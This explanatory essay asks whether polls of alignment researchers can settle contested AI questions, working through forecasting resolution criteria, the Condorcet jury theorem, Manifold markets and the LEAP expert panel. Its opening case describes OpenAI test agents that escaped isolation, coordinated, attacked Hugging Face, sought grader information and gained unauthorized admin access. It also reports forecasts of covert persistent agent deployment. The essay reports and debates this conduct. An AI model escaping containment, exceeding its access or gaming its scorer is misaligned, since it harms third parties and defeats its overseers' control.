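# Polling alignment researchers to settle contested questions about AI

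## What it means to settle a question by polling specialists

A specialist poll is a survey of people chosen for their expertise in a field. In artificial intelligence, most such polls have been about when researchers expect AI systems to reach some level of ability, or how dangerous they think those systems will be. A newer proposal is to use polls to settle contested questions about past events in AI, where informed people have read the largely public record and still disagree about what to conclude from it. The proposal is to ask people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to accept the result as the answer.

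### The Hugging Face dispute

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that works through a long task with little human supervision.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in environments designed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents got out, exchanged messages, divided up the work and attacked the site. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that more than 1,200 agents were involved, of which roughly 700 took part in the attack.

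OpenAI released a technical report in late August. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), three outside researchers published their own analysis at the same time: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

The investigation left Cotra alarmed. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* quotes her as writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was measuring from the misbehavior that researchers had documented six months earlier. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she saw a jump in scale, cooperation between agents, deceptiveness, and how ambitious and long-range the agents' misaligned goals were.

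The day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wrote on X that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to groupthink. The news site Common Dreams reported her view that people lack the skills to tell autonomy from a faulty reward function on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". The AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* summarizes an interview in which she argued that OpenAI had skipped basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She also argued that talk of autonomous models benefits the company because it shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful.

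Someone could accept both verdicts, believing that OpenAI neglected the basics and that its agents behaved in a way that brings a takeover closer. Cotra and Khlaaf disagree about how to interpret that behavior. Cotra treats what the agents did together as evidence of misaligned goals, while Khlaaf treats it as the predictable result of a bad reward.

Timing may explain a little of the gap, since Khlaaf's post came five weeks before the detailed reports, but the argument continued after they appeared. In September, when both reports were out, Olson attacked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as frustrated conspirators who died for the swarm. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* accepts most of the published account and still concludes "Obedience, not rebellion", because it defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its proposed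 test for agency is whether the system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values. The article also reports that a minority of the agents declined to take part and called the activity unethical, so a reader on Cotra's side could try to use that test against the article's conclusion.

Some facts are still missing, which affects how much of the dispute is about meaning. The outside investigators looked at events only up to July 13. Platformer points out that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters the following week, and that OpenAI has published very little about it. More disclosure might shift Cotra's estimate, but it probably wouldn't change what Khlaaf thinks "rogue" means.

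A short search found no poll of specialists on the incident, though it did not cover the forecasting platforms or LEAP, a standing panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The closest match was a survey of 103 authors of AI papers that the outlet Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, covers answers on human-level AI, self-improving systems and the pace of development. In July, nearly 1,400 tech company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, but it is a policy petition and does not record how many people disagree.

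### How a question gets resolved

To prevent this kind of quarrel in forecasting and betting, the question writer sets resolution criteria before anyone commits. These are the conditions under which the answer counts as yes or no. The writer also names a resolution source, which is the record, body or procedure that will decide.

Take a question that somebody could have posed in July: will at least 15 US states open investigations into OpenAI over the attack by September 30? The resolution source might be the public announcements of the state attorneys general. The criteria would need to cover awkward cases. A group of attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Does that instruction count as an investigation? The author has to say so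 beforehand. On the closing date somebody compares the source with the criteria and enters a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. (NPR reported in September that more than 15 states had opened investigations, so the answer would probably have been yes.)

Scoring a forecast or settling a bet requires a known outcome, recorded here as 1 for yes or 0 for no. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, giving (*p* − *o*)², where lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A bet works similarly, with money in place of the score.

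One of Cotra's claims would fit this routine if it were reworded. She thinks AI agents will likely be capable, within six months, of maintaining their own covert and persistent deployment inside an AI company. Capability is hard to observe, so the question would have to be about something else, perhaps whether a report that such a deployment had occurred was published by a set date.

Her 50% is an estimate of the distance to a takeover, not a probability, and there is no way to measure that distance. Similarly, two people can agree on every line of the transcripts and still disagree about whether "rogue" applies, and more transcripts would not resolve the disagreement.

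Official measures of AI incidents exist, but they cover related questions. California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents, and NPR says that the OpenAI incidents fall below the law's threshold. IST has its own loss-of-control scale, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental compromise of control). On August 6, IST rated the Hugging Face attack and two other recent sets of incidents Level 2. An incident reaches that level when it moves from a test environment into production systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same warning sign. In these cases, the sign was the unauthorized acquisition of resources.

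If Cotra and Khlaaf had agreed in June to abide by either yardstick, it would have served as a resolution source. They didn't, and neither has much reason to do so now. Khlaaf objects to the phrase that gives IST's scale its name. Cotra was trying to estimate how much distance remains to Level 5, and a rating of Level 2 doesn't show that.

A vote by alignment researchers would serve as the missing resolution source. This is called intersubjective resolution, in which what a group of people later say settles the question, rather than a measurement independent of them.

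### Measuring, forecasting and deciding

People use specialist polls to measure what a field thinks, to forecast, and to decide what happened. A poll can do one of these well and another badly.

If someone had surveyed alignment researchers on August 1 about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, many would presumably have said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. That was the common understanding, and Platformer's columnist admits he shared it until the investigators' report came out. But according to the transcripts, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the program that would score them. So the poll could have measured researchers' opinions accurately and still given the wrong explanation for the attack.

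A poll meant to forecast an event needs different respondents from one meant to measure what researchers believe. To predict whether an AI company will report a covert deployment of agents by the end of February 2027, an organizer might ask only the dozen researchers with the best records on earlier questions and average their probabilities. The average could be an excellent forecast, but it would be a poor guide to what alignment researchers believe, because the organizer chose the twelve for their accuracy and didn't ask the others.

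When a poll is used to decide a dispute, the most important thing is that the parties agree on the rules beforehand. Suppose two people bet $100 on whether the attack was a loss of control. They name 21 specialists and agree that a simple majority wins. The vote is 11 to 10, and the loser pays. The poll settled the bet, but it was a poor measure of opinion in the field, because the bettors chose the 21 themselves and one different name could have reversed the result. An outsider who wants to know what happened has learned mainly that the 21 are split.

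A poll measures what specialists believe, and it is easy to mistake that measurement for a decision. In the Cybernews survey of 103 people, 22.3% (23 people, by arithmetic) said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, and 3.9% (four people) said that nobody can build it. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Respondents gave these opposite answers even though they could all see the same public AI systems. The result is informative but rough, since the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about 8 percentage points either way even if the respondents were a random draw from the field. It can't settle whether AGI exists until somebody says what share of the vote would have counted as a yes.

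There are also disputes where a poll is simply the wrong tool, because a record could settle the point. After the first disclosures, many people argued that the incident showed current alignment techniques to be useless. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the argument invalid, in a post that Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reproduces. He suspected that OpenAI had never applied alignment training to some of the models involved. OpenAI knows whether it did. A vote among outsiders on that premise would be a vote on the contents of somebody else's files. (Shlegeris was careful about the other half of the question too, and said that he was unsure whether alignment training would have prevented the attack.)

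### Five choices behind every result

Whatever its purpose, an organizer of a specialist poll has to make five choices, and each can change the outcome.

1. Who is eligible? Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had "not gone rogue". He knows about break-ins, and the attack was a break-in. Whether he gets a vote depends on what kind of specialist the organizer has in mind.
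2. Who is invited? Organizers rarely reach everyone who is eligible. They work from a list, and the list may lean one way.
3. What is asked? "Did the agents follow their instructions?" sounds simple. Woodward's view was that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Astral Codex Ten answers with a clear no, because the benchmark asked for solutions by the intended method, and then adds that in another sense the AI did exactly what its training rewards. One respondent could honestly give both answers.
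4. When? Khlaaf, Woodward, Shlegeris and IST all gave their views before the August reports. Voters in July would have been judging a smaller and partly mistaken set of facts.
5. What share of votes decides? If 55 out of 100 say yes, the answer is yes under a simple majority and falls short under a two-thirds rule. The organizer must also say whether falling short means "no" or "unsettled".

The last choice includes how the organizer groups the answers. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping it. If both reports describe the same survey, there is a majority only when the "slow" and "stop" answers are added together.

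### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Eligibility is especially hard to settle here because people disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher. Defined narrowly, alignment researchers do technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals reliably. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* separates this strand of AI safety research from work on external control and security, which aims to contain a system whatever its goals. The narrow definition includes people who study how training shapes a model's goals but excludes containment specialists, even though the Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of containment.

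The narrow reading may also leave out Cotra. She does threat modeling at METR, working out how AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and her background is in funding AI safety work. An organizer who applied the reading strictly could exclude one of the three outside people who studied the incident most closely.

The wide reading covers anyone whose main work is making AI safe, including people who work on control, security, evaluation, threat modeling, forecasting and policy. Cotra clearly qualifies. Cybernews surveyed people who had written AI papers, and they do not qualify as a group on either reading, since most AI papers are not about safety.

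Khlaaf is hard to classify. She used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI and now works on AI at a policy institute, so her occupation fits the wide reading about as well as Cotra's does. Many people in the field would still hesitate to call her an alignment researcher, perhaps because she rejects the picture of autonomous, goal-directed systems that much of the field works from. But the poll is meant to settle whether that picture is right. An organizer who includes forecasters and threat modelers would need a reason other than her opinion to exclude her.

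## The case for letting a specialist poll decide

Supporters of using a poll to settle such disputes argue that forecasters are now asked questions that are easy to score, such as whether 15 states will open investigations into OpenAI. It matters more whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals of their own, but that has no obvious measure. Commentators debate it in columns and podcasts instead, where they don't have to admit mistakes.

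Supporters propose naming a panel of alignment researchers as the judge. A forecaster can then give a 70% chance that most of the panel will call a given attack a loss of control, and the panel's vote makes that forecast scoreable, even though nobody has found an instrument that detects loss of control. Supporters also claim that a group of specialists makes fewer mistakes than a single referee.

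### Rohin Shah's 2,000 researchers

In 2020 Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, asked when a majority of researchers working on AGI would agree with safety concerns. Ought, a research organization that was building forecasting tools, held a public competition on the question. Shah based the question on a hypothetical survey and described how it would work.

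1. The population is 2,000 people: the 1,000 AI researchers in industry with the highest salaries, and the 1,000 in academia with the most citations. Shah admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary.
2. Every year he talks to each of them about safety, to find out what they believe and not to teach them.
3. After each conversation he makes three yes/no judgments. Is this person's work related to AGI? Does the person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns? Does the person agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until somebody solves it?
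4. He divides the number of people with three yeses by the number with a yes to the first question.
5. The answer is the year in which that fraction reaches 0.5. If it never does, the question resolves as later than 2100.

The denominator includes everyone who does work related to AGI, even those who don't understand the concerns, and this can decide whether the threshold is met. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 do such work, 500 of those understand the concerns, and 390 of the 500 agree. The fraction is 390/800, or just under 49%, so the threshold is not met, even though 78% of the people who understand the concerns accept at least one of them. After looking through the 20 most-cited AI researchers, one competitor guessed that nine might qualify and that seven of the nine would agree. The competitor therefore gave a 65% chance that the field would reach the threshold within a couple of years, but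 then noticed that people who don't understand the concerns also belong in the denominator, and cut the estimate of the current fraction to about a third.

Shah wanted the answer because he thought that prestigious researchers' opinions affect what companies and governments do. A safer technique often costs more or works less well (researchers call this the alignment tax), and a company's decision-makers will accept this only if they think the risk is real. They get their views on the risk from senior researchers. A government deciding whether to regulate would probably defer to prestigious experts too.

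On this account, the result matters because powerful people act on it. Shah said he was assuming the risk was real, so he could not have used his fraction to find out whether it was. Supporters of polling can use his way of turning a vague question into a number, but they need a separate argument that the number is likely to be right.

The competition shows how useful a named judge can be. Nobody could wait decades for the fraction to reach 0.5, so Ought offered $200 to whoever best predicted Shah's probability distribution after he had read everyone's comments. He started with a 0.1% chance that the majority already existed, a median of about 20 years, and a 35% chance that it would come after 2100 or never. He ended with a 3% chance that it already existed and a 40% chance that it would come after 2100 or never. Ought could then compare every entry with his final distribution and pay the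 winner.

Ought also hoped to save Shah work. In real use, he would study the arguments in depth for one question in ten, and for the other nine he would skim them and adopt the predicted answer. A panel could save work the same way. If forecasters predict its verdicts well, an organizer could convene it for a random tenth of the disputes and use the forecasts for the rest.

Other forecasters have proposed resolution councils, small standing groups of volunteers with technical expertise who rule on questions that no dataset can answer. Some of those questions are counterfactual. For example, someone might have predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI system could reach superhuman strength at Othello purely by playing itself. The techniques existed by 2020, but if nobody had built such a system, a strict scorer would mark the prediction wrong. A council could rule on whether someone could have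 built it. Other questions depend on what a term means or how promising a research program looks, which makes them similar to the argument over "rogue". If the pool of volunteers is large enough, the organizer can also draw the judges for each ruling at random, so that nobody knows in advance whom to lobby.

### Why a group and not one referee

The classic argument for many judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number *n* of voters. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer. The votes are independent, which means that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

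P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *k* is the number of correct votes and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, P climbs toward 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, P falls toward 0.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 79% | 98% |
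| 51% of the time | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 21% | 2% |

Fifteen voters who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority about 79% of the time. A single referee who is right 85% of the time does better than the fifteen, and it takes 27 voters at 60% to match that accuracy. If the fifteen voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 21% of the time, and adding more voters like them lowers that figure.

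Alignment researchers will not always be in the top row. A poll on August 1 about why the agents attacked Hugging Face would probably have belonged in the bottom row, since the usual explanation at the time was wrong. The voters would also have made the same mistake, because they had read the same coverage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced LEAP, acknowledges that the usual case for the wisdom of crowds relies on independent and unbiased judgments.

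The same arithmetic supports a more modest argument that assumes nothing about competence. Suppose that 60% of the field would call the attack a loss of control and 40% would not. An organizer who picks one referee at random gets the minority view 40% of the time, while one who picks fifteen at random gets a minority verdict about 21% of the time. Random selection makes the votes independent in this calculation, even if everyone in the field relies on the same few sources. A larger panel therefore makes the verdict more predictable for forecasters and gives the loser of a bet less reason to blame the choice of referees. These benefits remain even if the question has no correct answer of the kind Condorcet assumed, although the panel is then a more reliable guide only to the field's majority view.

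### Markets that wait for somebody else's survey

Some prediction markets already use surveys to settle questions. On Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet play money on them, the 2024 market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves according to the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts runs this series of surveys, which questions authors from leading AI conferences. In 2022 the median respondent put 5% on AI's long-run impact being extremely bad. The market resolves yes if the next median is above 5%.

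The word "next" was ambiguous. AI Impacts had already run a survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and the median was again exactly 5%. If that survey counted, the answer was no. The market's author ruled that it did not, because the question dated from 2024, and chose to wait for that year's survey. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published it about 21 months later, in September 2026. The author had to extend the deadline in the meantime.

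Traders also had to decide which wording counted. ESPAI has a second question, specifically about catastrophe from humans losing control of AI, and one trader said its median had been 10% in every wave. On that wording, the threshold had already been met.

All this made the market price hard to interpret. The same trader put the chance of a yes at roughly 55% if the 2024 survey counted, but the chance was zero if the 2023 survey counted. Anyone who thought the two surveys equally likely to count should have priced the market at about 28%. The gap between 28% and 55% would have come entirely from uncertainty about which survey counted, not from what researchers believe about AI.

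Another market, Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, had no planned survey to rely on. It was due to resolve to the average, weighted by sample size, of all the year's sound surveys that asked for the probability of human extinction from AI. Its author had promised to consider running a survey if nobody else did, and later questioned 21 people at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The mean was 18.7% and the median 10%. In January 2026 the author announced that the market would resolve to the mean unless another survey turned up. With 21 respondents, one person who says 90% instead of 10% raises the mean by almost four percentage points. The author had also written the question, collected the answers and chosen between the mean and the median after seeing both. The open discussion of the choice suggests that the author was scrupulous, but this process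 was still far from the group of independent judges that supporters have in mind.

A prediction market can depend on a consensus without anyone taking a vote. To resolve Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, the author plans to ask three leading AI systems whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. A plan counts as safe only if two-thirds of well-informed people think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and if there is little reason to expect that delay would lower the danger. The author will also compare the AI systems' reports with what human experts are writing and see whether forecasts of catastrophe have fallen in other markets. Neither threshold comes with a list of voters, so no ballot could settle a dispute over whether agreement stood at 85% or 90%.

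### A standing panel with fixed dates

Supporters can reply that these problems come from improvised or borrowed surveys. An organizer who sets up a panel for the purpose can fix the wording and voting date in advance and publish the results on a schedule. LEAP is the closest thing to such a panel in AI.

Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. They drew on four communities:

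- **Computer scientists**, mostly heavily cited authors and authors of the top-rated papers at leading AI conferences.
- **Economists**, including leading figures across the discipline and specialists in AI and technology.
- **Industry staff** who had contributed to frontier models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money.
- **Policy researchers** at institutions prominent in the debate over AI.

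The organizers also invited people whom *TIME* magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues, which added another 172 invitations. By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The surveys also include 60 "superforecasters", who have records of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

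Alignment research is not one of the four categories, so LEAP could not settle the Hugging Face dispute on this proposal's terms. It does at least cover the range of opinion, since its best-represented policy organizations include the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk from AI.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, during which the organizers expect to send 12 surveys of five or six questions each. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. The surveys have come a little less often than monthly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The eighth ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Results have still appeared far sooner than ESPAI's.

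The eighth survey put a version of the present proposal to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this to happen if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to pass two tests:

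- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the majority will form before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. Because these years assume that the majority forms before 2100, multiplying the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance of a majority by 2050. That figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

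The question needs a panel because no one is going to test an AI system against high-performing professionals in every office job in the economy. Somebody will have to judge from partial evidence. But the Institute's wording is inconsistent. In a footnote to the same article, it describes AGI as a system that exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panelist in 2045 could reasonably vote yes under the main definition and no under the one in the footnote.

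### How the Institute defends resolving by panel

Murphy and colleagues use reputable data where it exists and plan to poll panelists only where it doesn't. On the closing date, panelists would give a "nowcast", their best estimate of the true value at that moment. The team cites earlier work by one of its members, Ezra Karger, and others, in which similar pooled expert forecasts turned out to be accurate. The team also plans to try intersubjective scoring, which rewards panelists based on how their answers compare with other panelists' answers, using formulas meant to encourage honesty.

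Supporters of specialist polls object mainly to vague questions. If a question has no agreed criteria, two forecasters with opposite views can each claim afterward to have been more accurate. Naming a panel to decide the question ends that dispute, whatever one thinks of the panel.

Supporters of a specialist poll can also point out that outside measures can fail. One LEAP question asks how well AI systems will score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI might stop reporting scores, or a system might turn out to have seen the problems in training. The Institute has therefore arranged for at least three specialists from outside the panel to help it decide the answer if either happens. This is a good argument for having specialists available in case data fails, but it is weaker support for polling them on questions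 that never had any data, because the Institute's specialists would be estimating a score that somebody could in principle obtain.

The Institute also limits what its panel can settle. One question is which of three written scenarios, for slow, moderate or rapid progress, will best match AI at the end of 2030. The panel will settle it by a vote in December 2030. The Institute lists that vote under "ground truth", which is reasonable because panelists are forecasting how the panel will vote. Another question is how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of credit cards, electricity or the rise of humans. The Institute refuses to resolve that one because it considers the question "inherently subjective".

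Both questions call for judgment. The main visible difference is that the three scenarios come with pages of concrete detail, such as the length of the freelance programming jobs AI can complete. "Was the Hugging Face attack a loss of control?" has no such detail and seems more like the question that the Institute leaves open. If an organizer wanted alignment researchers to vote on it, it would help to write two or three detailed accounts of the incident and ask which fits best.

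### Who will be on the panel in 2050

A fixed voting date solves the delay, but a forecast of what most panelists will say in 2050 is largely a forecast about people who have not yet been recruited. The experts who answered LEAP's first survey were 37 on average, so they will be about 62 in 2050 and 77 in 2065. The Institute has so far committed to running the panel for at least three years. The number of experts completing a survey has already fallen, by 23% between the first and second surveys and by another 4% between the second and third.

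For the 2030 scenario question, the Institute will recruit a new panel if the existing one has changed significantly or no longer exists. The new panel will be 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy specialists, which the Institute described as the current panel's makeup. But the 339 experts in the paper are about 22% computer scientists, 20% economists, 22% industry staff and 35% policy specialists, and Murphy and colleagues give each group equal weight when they report results.

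The panel's mix could decide a close vote. If 70% of computer scientists and 40% of everyone else agreed that AGI existed, the fallback panel would vote yes, with 52% in favor, and the panel of 339 would vote no, with 47% in favor. The four groups gave similar forecasts in LEAP's early surveys, so the difference may never matter. It would matter more on a panel of alignment researchers, because people disagree about who counts as one. The parties to a bet that closes within a year or two can largely avoid the problem by agreeing on a list of names.

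### Economists who sign their votes

Economists have polled themselves this way for more than a decade. The Kent Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, runs standing panels of prominent economists. LEAP's organizers invited members of its US panel to take part. In *AI and Productivity Growth*, the Center asked a panel of 50 economists, most of them at European universities, whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades. Each member could answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or choose "uncertain", and could add a confidence score and a comment. The Center publishes every vote under the economist's name, with a link to that person's earlier votes.

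In the published votes, 17 economists agreed (one strongly), 21 were uncertain and one strongly disagreed. Eleven did not answer. Those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed 17 to 1, but they made up 44% of those who answered and 34% of the whole panel. So whether the economists agree depends on how an organizer counts uncertain answers and non-responses, and a bet on this poll would have needed a rule for both.

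The signed comments show reasons for the votes that a tally leaves out. John Vickers of Oxford agreed, on the assumption that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona agreed on the same reading, but was unsure about growth compared with past decades. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, the only one to disagree, cited the slowdown in growth since the 1950s. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore about the baseline. In a poll on Hugging Face, comments like these would help distinguish a researcher who voted no because the agents were following a badly designed reward from one who voted no because OpenAI eventually shut them down.

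## The case that a poll reports opinion and not the fact

Naming a panel makes a question scoreable, but it also changes the question from "Was the Hugging Face attack a loss of control?" to "Will most of these alignment researchers say that it was?" Critics object that the two questions can have different answers. A forecast of the vote depends on the forecaster's beliefs about both the attack and the voters, and a reader who sees only the forecast can't separate them.

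Suppose a forecaster shares Khlaaf's view and sees only a 10% chance that the agents were out of control in any meaningful sense. The same forecaster might think that alignment researchers are quick to describe incidents that way, and so give an 85% chance that the panel will vote yes. The forecaster can sincerely hold both estimates without contradiction, but anyone who sees only the 85% will assume that the forecaster agrees with Cotra.

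A forecast of a panel's verdict combines three estimates:

- *p*, the probability that the claim is true;
- *h*, the probability that the panel says yes if the claim is true;
- *f*, the probability that the panel says yes if the claim is false.

The forecaster should then answer

P(panel says yes) = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Only *p* is about the event itself. The forecast is certain to equal *p* only if *h* is 1 and *f* is 0, that is, if the forecaster trusts the panel completely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem in late 2025, when it published the first results from LEAP.

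### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

The question about three scenarios for 2030 came from LEAP's first survey. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. Experts estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. Their average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

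In their paper, released on November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The paper also described the question in two other ways. According to the executive summary, the team asked whether the average panelist would say that progress was slow, moderate or rapid. According to a footnote, the team asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

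Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticized the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Institute had also announced its results. Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could have anchored people's answers. Bouchard also noticed that the Institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it reported the result. Someone can think the rapid scenario will be the closest of the three without expecting everything in it to come true.

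Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, accepted the point about "best matching" and promised to revise the text. But Murphy defended the use of probabilities as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, and cited earlier research on scoring forecasts this way. Murphy conceded that the paper had not made that appeal clear and needed a note to explain it. The indirect wording had the advantage of letting the Institute reward people for accurate answers.

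On November 20, Bouchard also objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. One panelist might think there is a 51% chance that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", and another might be 99% sure of it. Both should answer 30%. Similarly, a model that predicts Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote does not give him a 55% chance of winning the election, and nobody can work out his chance from that figure alone.

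Bouchard was not certain of the argument and had trouble persuading the Institute, so titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a stronger reputation for mathematics, raised it with Murphy and Karger. By December 2 the Institute had corrected the paper and the forum announcement. The paper now said that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal published a full account, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

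### The chance that the panel says "rapid"

The account separates three questions that the Institute had treated as one. The direct question is how likely rapid progress is. The verdict question is how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The vote-share question is what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid". The Institute asked the vote-share question, described something like the verdict question in its footnote, and reported the answers as if it had asked the direct question.

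To show that the verdict question differs from the direct one, titotal imagines a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. For simplicity, progress is either rapid or slow. The forecaster thinks the panel has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow.

1. Progress is rapid and the panel says so: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207.
2. Progress is slow and the panel says "rapid" anyway: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154.
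3. The panel says "rapid", rightly or wrongly: 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361.

So the forecaster must answer 36%, even though their actual belief is 23%. More than two-fifths of the 36% comes from cases where the panel is wrong.

The panel in this example is biased toward "rapid", but the gap doesn't depend on bias. If the forecaster expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is still 28%. An unlikely claim has more chances to be wrongly accepted than wrongly rejected, so the panel's errors raise the forecast. For a likely claim, they lower it. With the 90% and 20% in the example, the two kinds of error cancel out when the forecaster thinks rapid progress is two-thirds likely. Forecasts range from 20%, for someone certain that rapid progress won't happen, to 90%, for someone certain that it will.

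### The share of the panel that says "rapid"

For the vote-share question, suppose the panel has 57 members. The forecaster expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens and 11 if it doesn't, and still gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The 49 and 11 don't need to add up to 57, because they describe different futures.

The forecaster has to give one number, and the best number depends on how the organizer scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

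0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 = 11.27 + 8.47 = 19.74.

That is about 20 votes, or 35% of the panel. The forecaster gives this answer as a hedge against a large miss, which squaring penalizes heavily, and doesn't expect the result to be anywhere near 20. An answer of 11 would be exactly right 77% of the time, but the other 23% of the time it would miss by 38 votes, for a penalty of 1,444. Its average penalty would be about 332, compared with about 256 for an answer of 20.

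If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the forecaster should answer 11 votes, or about 19% of the panel (20% in titotal's rounding). Raising the answer from 11 to 12 makes the error one vote larger 77% of the time and one vote smaller 23% of the time, so it isn't worth it. (The post prints 13 votes in place of 11, but its results of 20 and 11 only follow if the lower number is 11. With 13, they would be 21 and 13.)

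LEAP scores this question by squared error, according to titotal, so the forecaster should answer 35%. The table applies the same assumptions about the panel to forecasters with other beliefs.

| Belief in rapid progress | Chance that the panel says "rapid" | Best vote share, squared error | Best vote share, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 23% | 19% |
| 23% | 36% | 35% | 19% |
| 60% | 62% | 59% | 86% |
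| 80% | 76% | 73% | 86% |

Under absolute error, the answer shows only whether the forecaster thinks rapid progress is more likely than not. Squared error preserves more information, but a reader can't recover it without knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to respond. An expert who gave rapid progress a 5% chance and expected the panel to split as in the example would have answered 23%, which is the figure the Institute published. An expert who gave it a 33% chance would have answered the same if they thought the panel would be reluctant to say "rapid", with 60% of members choosing it if rapid progress happened and 5% if it didn't.
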